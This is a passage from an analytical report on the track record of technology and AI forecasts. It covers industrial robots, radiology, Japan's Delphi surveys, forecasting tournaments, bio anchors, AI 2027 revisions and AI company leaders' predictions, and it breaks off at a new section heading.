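The main technical difficulty was the number of rare situations on the road, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress falling from a truck. Suppose a car meets something it can't handle once every 10,000 miles. A test driver might not see a problem for months, but a fleet that covers a million miles a day would have 100 every day, and each one could block a street or injure someone. A company therefore has much more work left than a good demonstration suggests.

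Mining companies avoided much of this difficulty. They began using driverless haul trucks commercially in 2008, twelve years before the public service in Phoenix. A mine's owner can keep out pedestrians, map every road and make human drivers follow rules that suit the machines. Companies may therefore be able to adopt some kinds of AI on sites they control before the general public does. A quarry or a warehouse is a better candidate than a building site, where the layout changes every week and several contractors work at once.

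### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, a period that has now passed.

AI did become very good at reading many kinds of medical images, and hospitals use it to flag urgent scans and measure tumors. But the profession did not shrink. American hospitals were short of radiologists in 2025, and training programs offered a record number of places. Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. He has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

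He mistook the best-known part of the job for the whole job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with the patient's history, discuss it with other doctors and carry out some procedures. Early AI products typically detected one or a few conditions, while a radiologist is responsible for anything the image may show. A hospital that bought a program to detect strokes still needed someone to notice an unexpected tumor on the same scan. Legal responsibility also remained with the doctor, and demand for scans kept growing.

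This case is weaker evidence about AGI than it may seem, because Hinton was forecasting the effect of narrow image-recognition programs, whereas AGI, by definition, could do most of the non-physical parts of a radiologist's job. The objection that AI can do only one task would no longer apply, but the question of who is responsible for a mistake would remain.

### Forecasts that were too low

Underestimates get little attention, so a list of famous failed predictions would be misleading. The Bureau of Standards' forecasts of robot sales in 1985 were too low, and some other technologies exceeded their forecasts by much more.

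Two past forecasts underestimated the spread of mobile phones. In 1967 the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, published a list of changes that would "almost certainly" occur before the end of the century. Kay, who came across the report in 1998, found that it was right about many things, including computerized banking, fax machines and the general use of automation in management and production. But it predicted that people would carry pagers and only "perhaps" pocket phones as well. In the early 1980s the consulting firm McKinsey reportedly told the telephone company AT&T to expect about 900,000 American mobile phone users by 2000, when there were in fact more than 100 million.

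Solar power also grew much faster than expected. In 2009 the International Energy Agency projected that global solar capacity would reach about 244 gigawatts in 2030. It passed that level in 2016, after seven years instead of 21, which is a slip ratio of 0.3. The projection was not quite a prediction, because the agency had assumed that governments would keep their existing policies, but many people used it as one. It also badly underestimated how quickly panels would become cheaper.

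Factories make phones and solar panels in enormous numbers, so each increase in sales helps to lower the price. One customer's phone also works much like another's, and buyers can start small. Robots in the 1980s lacked these advantages. A company that bought one usually had to redesign part of its production line around it and hope that the investment would pay off.

Computer-aided design (CAD), which replaced drawing boards with software, spread more like the phones. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that annual sales grew from under $25 million in 1973 to over $1 billion in 1981. By then they were several times as large as robot sales. Users still needed training and support, but an engineering department could adopt the software without rebuilding the factory. AI for designing parts or handling purchasing would probably spread more like CAD than like robots.

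### From demonstration to ordinary use

Companies that sold early automation often had to finish developing their products after selling them, at their customers' expense or their own. The Office of Technology Assessment found that robot makers were delivering products they hadn't yet perfected, and that customers needed a great deal of help to make them work. A buyer who had seen a robot weld perfectly at a trade show might reasonably have thought it was finished. One person in the industry compared the roughly $200 million of robot sales in 1982 with about $500 million in costs, a situation Conigliaro called "profitless prosperity".

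Much of the difficulty was in fitting the robot into the factory. Evans and colleagues reported in 1978 that a spot-welding robot for a car plant cost $60,000 to $65,000. The plant then spent another $20,000 to $25,000 on equipment to hold the work in the right place, because the robot couldn't see it. Smith and Wilson's panel expected robots to account for only 30% of the cost of the larger systems that included them. At that proportion, the buyer of a $100,000 system would still pay $70,000 if the robot were free.

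Participants in the 1979 workshop said that companies still required robots to pay for themselves within one or two years. The $100,000 system would therefore have to save at least $50,000 a year. Even if the robot were free, the system would have to save $35,000 a year, which a small manufacturer might not manage.

Variation in the work also caused problems. When large steel plates are welded, the heat can warp them and move the joint by several inches. A human welder sees this and adjusts, but a 1970s robot would have continued along its original path. Assembly was even harder, and in 1977 the specialists agreed that no suitable robot was on sale. Two years later, they wanted assembly robots to complete a cycle in two to six seconds. A robot with a four-second cycle makes 900 attempts an hour, so even with a 99% success rate, someone has to deal with nine failures an hour, and the factory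 may save very little labor.

The experts had expected better sensors to solve much of this problem. Both workshops predicted that even complex robot vision would be on sale before 1985, and by 1984 vision systems were helping robots spread into inspection and assembly. However, most robots in American car plants were still welding. The workshops were fairly accurate about when the technology would exist, but its arrival didn't make robots common in the difficult jobs.

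New technology also has to beat the alternatives available when it arrives. Unimation's early robots competed with plentiful labor, and the Fifth Generation computers competed with cheap workstations. AGI will compete with narrower AI that factories already use. If a simple program can schedule a plant's deliveries almost as well as AGI, the owner may see no reason to replace it.

AGI could plausibly shorten the delay that held back earlier technologies. Much of the cost of installing automation is skilled work, such as designing fixtures, writing control software and finding out why a machine has stopped. AGI could do much of this work itself, and its users could explain a task in plain language instead of hiring programmers to write thousands of rules. None of the machines in these cases could help to install itself, so applying their slip ratios directly to AGI may give dates that are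 too late.

The argument is strongest for work done on computers. AGI could redesign a production line in an afternoon, but the factory would still have to order the equipment, stop production to install it and check that it was safe. A manufacturer whose current machine will last another ten years may also wait to replace it.

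## How accurate are long-range technology forecasts in general?

A few researchers have measured how often technology forecasts come true by scoring every forecast in large batches of old ones. This is more reliable than judging from stories about robots, mobile phones and driverless cars, because people mostly retell the spectacular misses and the lucky hits. The reported success rates range from 10% to about 80%. Much of that range seems to come from the scoring rules, since a forecast may count as correct when one working machine exists, when a third of firms own one, or when something vaguely similar appears ten years late. The lower rates are the better guide to a claim about common use by a set year.

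### Japan's national surveys

The largest collection of long-range technology forecasts comes from Japan, where the government has run a Delphi survey of science and technology about every five years since 1971. Each survey lists hundreds of possible developments, or topics, and experts estimate when each will happen. The median answer becomes the predicted year. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys, including many repeats, had turned out by the end of 2009. Twelve expert panels rated each topic as fully realized, partly realized or not realized, and about 70% had come true at least in part.

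The "partly realized" rating was broad. A topic qualified if some of its content had happened, or if it had happened on one reading of the wording but not another. The 1992 survey predicted that AI mimicking the brain's thought processes would exist by 2017, and the panels rated this partly realized in 2009, 13 years before ChatGPT. Orbital space tourism, predicted for 2016, received the same rating, presumably because a few very rich people had already been to orbit.

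Full realization is much rarer. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the ratings about 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Year of rating | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
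| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The later surveys were probably harder, so the fall from 28% to 10% may not reflect a steady loss of skill. In the first survey, 24% of the topics had near-term predicted dates, compared with under 2% in the fifth, and Yokoo found that topics with early dates came true more often.

The first survey's score is also somewhat inflated. *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, from NISTEP, the government institute that now runs the surveys, says the assessors scored only 530 of the 644 topics. They included topics due by the time of the assessment, and apparently included later ones only if they had already come true. Counting the other 114 as unrealized would lower the first survey's full realization rate from 28% to about 23%.

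The Institute for Future Engineering points to a different change: topics about widespread use grew from 19% of the first survey to 27% of the fifth. Assessors find these topics hard to judge, so they usually rate them partly realized. This can't explain much of the fall, because even if no such topic ever counted as fully realized, an increase of 8 percentage points in their share would have lowered the full rate by only about 3 points. But "common industrial use" by 2035 is the kind of claim that tends to be rated only partly realized.

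#### Did the topics come true on time?

The panels didn't compare the predicted year with the actual one, because the actual year was often hard to determine. A development predicted for 1985 that happened in 2005 therefore counted as a success.

The predicted dates for some topics moved later from one survey to the next. In 1977 the experts expected doctors to have practical ways of stopping cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. Later surveys moved the date to around 2000, then the early 2000s, then 2007 or later. In the ninth survey, in 2009, experts expected a suitable drug by 2023. If such a drug had reached hospitals in 2009, all the earlier predictions would have counted as realized.

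The experts also predicted some advances too late. Of the topics they expected to be realized after the assessment date, 20–30% had already come true at least in part. In the sixth survey, experts expected the cloning of livestock from body cells to be practical by 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo sees this as a weakness of the Delphi method, because a median hides the views of the minority who expect a breakthrough. A median date for AGI could miss a breakthrough for the same reason.

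The fifth survey allows a rough estimate of how many topics came true on time. About 80% of its topics had predicted dates between 2001 and 2010, so most of these were due when the panels rated them in late 2009. Even if this group included every fully realized topic (about 10% of the total), only about one in eight of the group had fully come true. That is far below a half, even though a perfect score was unlikely because each predicted date was a median, which half of the experts expected the topic to miss.

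The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) repeated the exercise for the surveys of the 1990s. Its assessors looked for evidence in press releases and news articles, sent the unclear cases to a network of experts, and then had specialists review the results. Again, about 70% of the 1,596 topics assessed had come true fully or in part. From the fifth survey, the list included only the 147 topics that earlier panels had rated unrealized. Without them, the rate would be between 67% and 77%, probably nearer the top of that range.

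Accuracy also varied by field. According to Yokoo, a high share of information technology forecasts were fully realized, while transport and energy forecasts did poorly overall. Cost was a frequent obstacle in energy, transport and construction. In communications, about 30% of the failed topics in the fourth and fifth surveys failed because another technology had already met the need. For example, experts expected an international network of digital telephone lines (ISDN) to reach almost every country by 2004, but an alternative made it unnecessary.

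### Forecasts scored on their dates

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, did compare predicted dates with actual ones. Their scoring rule and success rates appear in a review of earlier work by Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year:

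|actual year − predicted year| ≤ 0.3 × (predicted year − year of forecast)

A forecast made in 2026 for 2035 has a horizon of nine years. The margin is 30% of that, or 2.7 years, so the forecast would be a hit if the event happened between about 2032 and 2038. A hit therefore has a slip ratio from 0.7 to 1.3. Delays by a factor of two, which were typical of the 1964 RAND forecasts, would be misses.

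By this rule, about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were hits, but only 14% of those eleven or more years ahead were. The rule also gave distant forecasts more leeway. A two-year forecast had to be right to within about seven months, while a 20-year forecast could be off by six years. Measured in years, accuracy therefore fell even faster than these percentages suggest.

The 14% measures how often things happened close to their predicted date, not how often they happened by that date. If AGI became common in industry in 2030, a 2026 forecast of 2035 would be a miss under this rule, although the claim "by 2035" would be true. If it became common in 2037, the forecast would be a hit, although the claim would be false.

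Fye and colleagues also found that predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early. This finding probably covers only events that did happen, because an event that never happens has no delay to measure. If about half of those events happened by their predicted dates, the share of all predicted events that did so was probably below half, though it could easily have been well above 14%.

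Most of the well-known forecasts in the history of automation were too early, but the even split suggests that this may not be typical of technology forecasts in general. It may be typical only of famous predictions, or of predictions about factories.

Fye and colleagues tested nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They also observed that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they couldn't explain why from their data.

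### Computing forecasts for 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate all 100. The panel judged fewer than half to be good forecasts that had come true in time. The share was about 80% in computing and communication and below about 50% in every other field.

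Kahn and Wiener called every item on their list very likely, so if they were well calibrated, perhaps 80% or 90% of the items should have come true. Their confidence was about right in computing but much too high elsewhere. Their forecasts were also lenient about timing, because an innovation could arrive at any time in 33 years.

Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because in 1967 its costs were already falling and its capabilities rising steadily. This supports some confidence in AI forecasts that extend a measured trend, but less in forecasts of industrial adoption, which depends on more than the technology's price and performance.

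### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, scored 81 forecasts of what ground warfare would be like in 2020. The forecasts came from work published between 1991 and 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, an army study and a novel. Ten senior army scientists each rated only the forecasts in fields they knew. They could give partial credit, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti based the final score on the prevailing opinion, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable raters.

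The average score was 0.76, but a forecast could count as entirely true even if nobody was using the technology routinely. It was enough for any technologically developed country to have a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was being used experimentally. The study came out in 2018, so a few of the forecasts marked as failures still had two years to come true.

Kott and Perconti had a sensible reason for leaving out adoption. Armies often don't buy a new weapon in quantity until they need it, so low adoption may reflect the lack of a war more than the state of the technology. They recommend this approach generally, arguing that measuring adoption "unduly conflates technology maturity with market and competitive conditions". That seems right for deciding which research to fund, but the 2035 question is as much about those conditions as about the technology's maturity.

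Forecasts about information technology scored higher here as well. The 38 about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The forecasts could not all have earned perfect ratings, because some contradicted each other. For instance, one forecaster expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft, while another expected none on any ground or air vehicle.

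The review also describes a much smaller study of mental health care. In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments and predicted that nine would occur over the next 30 years and nine wouldn't. Thirteen of the 18 predictions, or 72%, proved right. That rate is close to the military result, but someone guessing by coin toss would get nine right on average and at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

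### Forecasts of 30% adoption

The forecasts closest to the 2035 question come from TechCast, a long-running project that William Halal described in a 2013 paper. According to Kott and Perconti, each TechCast forecast gives the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries. Halal reported an average error of +3/−1 years for forecasts made ten years ahead, which presumably means that technologies typically reached 30% adoption between one year earlier and three years later than predicted.

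That would be remarkably good. Fye and colleagues' rule allows a ten-year forecast to be off by up to three years in either direction, so a typical TechCast forecast would pass. More than 60% of the forecasts in Fye and colleagues' sample failed under the same rule. Either TechCast's experts were far better than other forecasters, or the project scored them more leniently.

The scoring is open to some doubt because the project apparently relied on experts it chose to decide when a technology had reached 30% adoption. Adoption is difficult to measure even with a good survey. A change of wording in a Census Bureau survey more than doubled the measured share of American manufacturers using AI. An expert without a survey could easily misjudge the date by several years, and one who knows the predicted date may be biased toward it. An average error in years also leaves out technologies that have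 never reached 30%, which are the worst failures. The TechCast result is encouraging, but an independent check against adoption data would be much stronger evidence.

### Why the results run from 10% to 80%

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokoo | 4,320 topics from Japan's first five surveys | up to about 30 | Came true at least in part, at any time before the assessment | about 70% |
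| Institute for Future Engineering | Japan's fifth survey, 1,149 topics | about 20 | Came true in full by 2009 | 10% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated forecasts from many sources | up to 10 | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated forecasts from many sources | 11 or more | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Judged good and in time for 2000 | about 80% in computing, under about 50% elsewhere |
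| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–29 | Working system exists, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |
| Halal | TechCast forecasts | 10 | Error in the year of 30% adoption | +3/−1 years |

An invented example shows how much a forecast's accuracy depends on the scoring rules. In 2000 an engineer predicts that robots will inspect gas pipelines by 2015. A company starts selling one in 2013, but it gets stuck at bends. Better models follow, and 30% of pipeline operators use one by 2024. Kott and Perconti's raters would probably call the prediction true, because a robot was on sale before 2015. A Japanese panel in 2020 might well call it partly realized. Fye and colleagues' rule allows a margin of 4.5 years, so the prediction would be a hit if the engineer meant the first sale but a miss if she meant common use. By TechCast's measure, her forecast was nine years too early.

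Partial credit has the largest visible effect on measured accuracy. In Japan's fifth survey, the success rate is 68% if partly realized topics count and 10% if they don't. That gap covers most of the range of success rates across all the studies. The military forecasts are less sensitive to partial credit because most of their scores were 0 or 1. Even so, 73% of them scored above one half, 81% scored at least one half, and 89% pointed to what Kott and Perconti considered a promising direction for research.

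When a forecast is vague, judges have to decide what the forecaster meant. Kott and Perconti dropped the vaguest statements, such as "growing role of information", which removed some easy successes. They also made cautious statements definite, changing "technology X may be available if research goes well" to "technology X will be available", which made failure more likely. Vagueness doesn't always help the forecaster. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often.

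The judges usually came from the same fields as the forecasters. An engineer who has seen a prototype work may count a technology as realized long before a factory manager would. It's hard to tell how large this bias is, because none of these studies also had outsiders rate the same forecasts.

All of the studies also assess only what people predicted, so they miss technologies that nobody foresaw. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than any problem with their ratings. A forecaster could score 80% on a list of modest improvements and fail to mention the invention that changed the industry.

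### Which figures apply to common use by 2035

Fye and colleagues' 38–39% is the most relevant rate for a date nine years away, but by their standard a forecast could count as correct even if it came true as late as 2038. Many of the forecasts in their sample may have been easier than this one, which requires both that AGI arrive and that 30% of industrial firms adopt it. The one-in-eight estimate from Japan's fifth survey is a useful lower comparison, although those forecasts looked about twice as far ahead.

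The high scores for computing in 2000 and for military systems in 2020 are relevant mainly to when AGI will arrive. They suggest that experts can often predict which information technologies will exist within a few decades, which is some reason to take forecasts of AGI's arrival seriously. But most of the scored forecasts were about particular devices and systems, and AGI would have to do "nearly all economically useful cognitive work," which is far broader.

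Only TechCast tested forecasts of when technologies would be adopted, which is what the 2035 question is about, but its reported accuracy is the hardest to trust. If its errors were as small as reported, a well-made forecast that AGI will reach 30% adoption in 2035 would probably be off by no more than a few years. If they were larger, the best evidence on adoption is the record of how quickly earlier technologies spread.

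## Have forecasts of the past decade expected too much of AI, or too little?

Since 2016, most groups of forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do. The main exceptions are AI company leaders and others who make bold public predictions, who have usually expected advances too early. Economic forecasts have a more mixed record. AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work grew faster than forecasters expected, but GDP and employment have changed little so far, as most of them predicted.

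### AI researchers' milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high school history essay or playing poker at championship level. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the writer Scott Alexander, compares their median dates with events up to 2023 and counts six milestones that came earlier than forecast and six that came late or were overdue. AI wrote a good enough history essay in 2023, the predicted year. Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' range of likely dates.

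The even score partly reflects when Alexander counted, in 2023. All six early milestones had a predicted date of 2026, while any late milestone must have been due by 2023. The survey also contained a much larger error that nobody could see at the time. The researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, but AI was doing so by 2026, after ten years instead of 50, a slip ratio of 0.2.

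Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and 740 researchers, most of them new. According to Alexander, nine milestones came earlier than this group predicted and none came later. That comparison is unfair because the earliest date the group gave was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. But some individual answers were clearly wrong. The researchers expected AI to reach championship level at poker in 2027, when it had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and passed five more milestones, which the researchers had put four to ten years away. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones also had almost no relationship to the actual order.

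Alexander's explanation is that researchers tend to give a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Someone who thinks of a problem as "about six years away" would have said 2022 in the first survey and 2028 in the second. If AI solved it in 2023, the first answer would look accurate and the second far too late, although the same habit produced both. The data partly fit this explanation. The typical prediction moved three years between the surveys, when it would have moved six if researchers had kept to their waits and not at all if they had kept to their dates. The apparent accuracy of the 2016 survey was therefore probably largely luck.

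Researchers' worst miss was on when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class, named for the prizes offered for solving seven famous math problems. In December 2024, their median forecast was about 2054. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, in September 2026. That took 21 months instead of about 30 years, a slip ratio of 0.06.

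In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have named AI solving a Millennium problem as a sign that it was time to panic. His recollection counts against the suspicion that people now emphasize mathematics because AI happens to have done well at it. He objects to people who now choose a new sign each time AI reaches the last one.

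### The forecasting tournaments

Professional forecasters also underestimated AI. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, held a contest to predict how well AI systems would score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. A Google system scored about 50% that month.

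Forecasts in the contest for 2023 were too low again, but Steinhardt had learned from the first miss and adjusted his own. The actual MATH score of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. On MMLU, a test covering dozens of academic subjects, the result fell at his 66th percentile. Both results were close to the middle of his range.

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. They made their last forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*).

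By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to four AI results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
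| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These appear to be the probabilities each group gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred. If so, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions, because half of the results should fall above its median and half below. Both groups were far below 50%, and the superforecasters were further below. Four related results are too few to measure the bias precisely, but all eight probabilities are under 50%.

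Superforecasters and experts were nevertheless about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Most of these concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Expecting little change therefore helped superforecasters on most subjects, although it made their AI forecasts worse.

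It is too early to judge their longer forecasts. The median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. To qualify, a system would have to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn an old Atari game quickly. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. AI experts gave a 9% chance, but only five of them answered.

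Hadshar found that superforecasters' answers depended heavily on the wording. They gave about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, but in a follow-up survey they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The follow-up used a demanding definition that required cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or transform the world as much. That may explain the difference, or the superforecasters may have had no stable view.

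### The expert panel's first results

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, began with 339 experts, according to Murphy and colleagues, and few of its questions have reached their deadlines. On one that has, most forecasters expected generative AI to assist 4% of American work hours by the end of 2025, but Todd reports that the actual share was 5.7%.

The starting figure may explain part of this miss. When the institute announced the panel's forecasts for 2030, it gave the current share as 2%, but later accounts put it at about 4.1% in November 2024. A forecaster who believed the share was 2% and predicted 4% was expecting it to double.

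Another early result concerns METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. AI usually succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve and finds the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. An 80% time horizon of three hours means the system completes about four in five of the tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the AI itself may need only a few minutes.

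The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP asked about this on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of

8.4 months ÷ log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 7 months

The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that experts expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks. The survey stayed open for another three days, so a few panelists may have seen the result before they answered.

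The comparison exaggerates the speed of progress, because the record jumps whenever METR tests a much better system and then stays level for a while. Even so, the experts' forecast could be right only if AI hardly improved for the rest of the year.

### Why the "biological anchors" model was too slow

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published the best-known attempt to calculate the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median date was in the early 2050s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using biological comparisons ("anchors") such as the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow, to find the year it would be enough.

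Growth comes from spending more money, buying cheaper chips and finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Multiplying these together gives the growth in "effective compute". If it must grow by a factor *R* and grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait is

*t* = log *R* / log *g*

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* explains that Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, while Epoch AI later measured 10.7 times. If effective compute had to grow by a factor of a trillion (10¹²), this would take about 22 years at Cotra's rate and about 12 at the measured rate. Her full model was more complicated and gave later dates than this simple version, but underestimating growth made its dates later too.

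Most of the difference came from algorithms, which Cotra assumed would improve by about 30% a year. They improved by about 200%. Correcting only this number raises yearly growth to a factor of about 8.3 and cuts the wait in the example to 13 years. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and she assumed that for transformative AI it would take nearly 32 months to halve. The image task was easy by then, so researchers had already made many of the possible improvements, while many more remained at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

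In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Neither year has arrived, so only the inputs can be judged "too slow". The tournament's superforecasters expected even slower progress. When Hadshar used some of their forecasts as inputs to Cotra's model, the median date was around 2080.

The model's range was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, suggested that this happened because Cotra had entered single numbers for important quantities instead of ranges. With a wide range for algorithmic progress, the model would have shown how much its forecast depended on it.

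### The revisions of "AI 2027"

The forecasts behind AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, have moved several times, both earlier and later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events up to the start of 2026. It found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. As more data came in, the estimate rose to 75% in July and to 70–90% in August.

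The slip ratio is one divided by the pace. At a pace of 65% it is about 1.5, so an event the scenario placed two years ahead would take three years. At 90% it is 1.1. Famous forecasts of automation in factories and offices had much higher slip ratios than either.

The authors' own forecasts moved more than these ratios would suggest:

- In April 2025 they gave 2028 as a rough median for a superhuman coder.
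- Later that year their model, run with Eli Lifland's median settings, gave May 2031 for an "automated coder" and March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher. An automated coder exists when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.
- In August 2026 the three authors' medians for an automated coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.
- In November 2026 all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027.

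A comparison of Lifland's model run with his November forecast shows that the date for a superhuman AI researcher moved at least four years earlier in about a year. A company planning an investment around either date would have had to redo its plan.

METR's estimate for Anthropic caused the last change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if the estimate is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the original scenario. They looked for the error in their August model's numerical settings and structure and found some possible causes, but they call the analysis highly preliminary.

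Two decisions in the August update look unfortunate now. The group changed the model to reflect that better software helps only after a company has trained a new system with it, which made very fast progress less likely in its forecasts. The group was also somewhat encouraged that three methods gave similar dates. Three months later, it concluded that the model was wrong.

### Company leaders and other public predictions

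Leaders of AI companies have made many predictions with dates attached. The table gives a sample, mostly from the list kept by jessicata, a blogger who grades AI predictions every year. Altman's claim about agents comes from the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

| Who, and when | Claim | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
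| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents will join the workforce | 2025 | Missed, according to the ledger |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything will exist | End of 2026 | Almost certain to miss |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI will be able to make very small discoveries | 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI will be able to make more significant discoveries | 2028 or later | Met early, in 2026 |
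| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" will emerge | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | AGI will probably be developed during the president's term | January 2029 | Open |

Some of these verdicts depend on how the forecast is interpreted. Amodei may have meant lines of code, which AI can easily produce in bulk, or code that companies use. jessicata judged him wrong on any meaningful measure, but readers disagreed about what he had meant. Altman's claim could be true if it meant that a few companies used agents for real work, or false if it meant that agents were common in ordinary firms.

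Companies' forecasts can also be too cautious. In 2025, OpenAI expected only very small discoveries in 2026, but its own system solved the Navier–Stokes problem that September.

Predictions that attract attention are a biased sample. The ledger focuses on the most prominent claims, and only one of the five resolved so far came true. jessicata also found that most of the predictions for 2025 overestimated AI, but pointed out that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect impressive progress.

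Scoring forecasts as right or wrong can hide how close they were. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. His forecast counts as wrong, but it missed by about nine months, whereas the median researcher's forecast in December 2024 missed by 28 years.

Skeptics have also been both right and wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Many of them concerned reliability and business, and Marcus notes in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that agents were still unreliable and few AI companies were making a profit. But in 2025 he also dismissed former Google head Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", and that forecast turned out to be one of the best of the year.

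A longer record comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. The report has graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The 2025 predictions had the lowest share of full hits, at two out of ten.

The authors grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for each verdict. They were better at predicting what AI companies would do (75%, with half credit) than what would happen in hardware (44%) or investment (38%), although some of these categories contain only four predictions. They say they get the timing wrong more often than the direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that within a year someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, which was too early.

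### Was almost everyone too slow?

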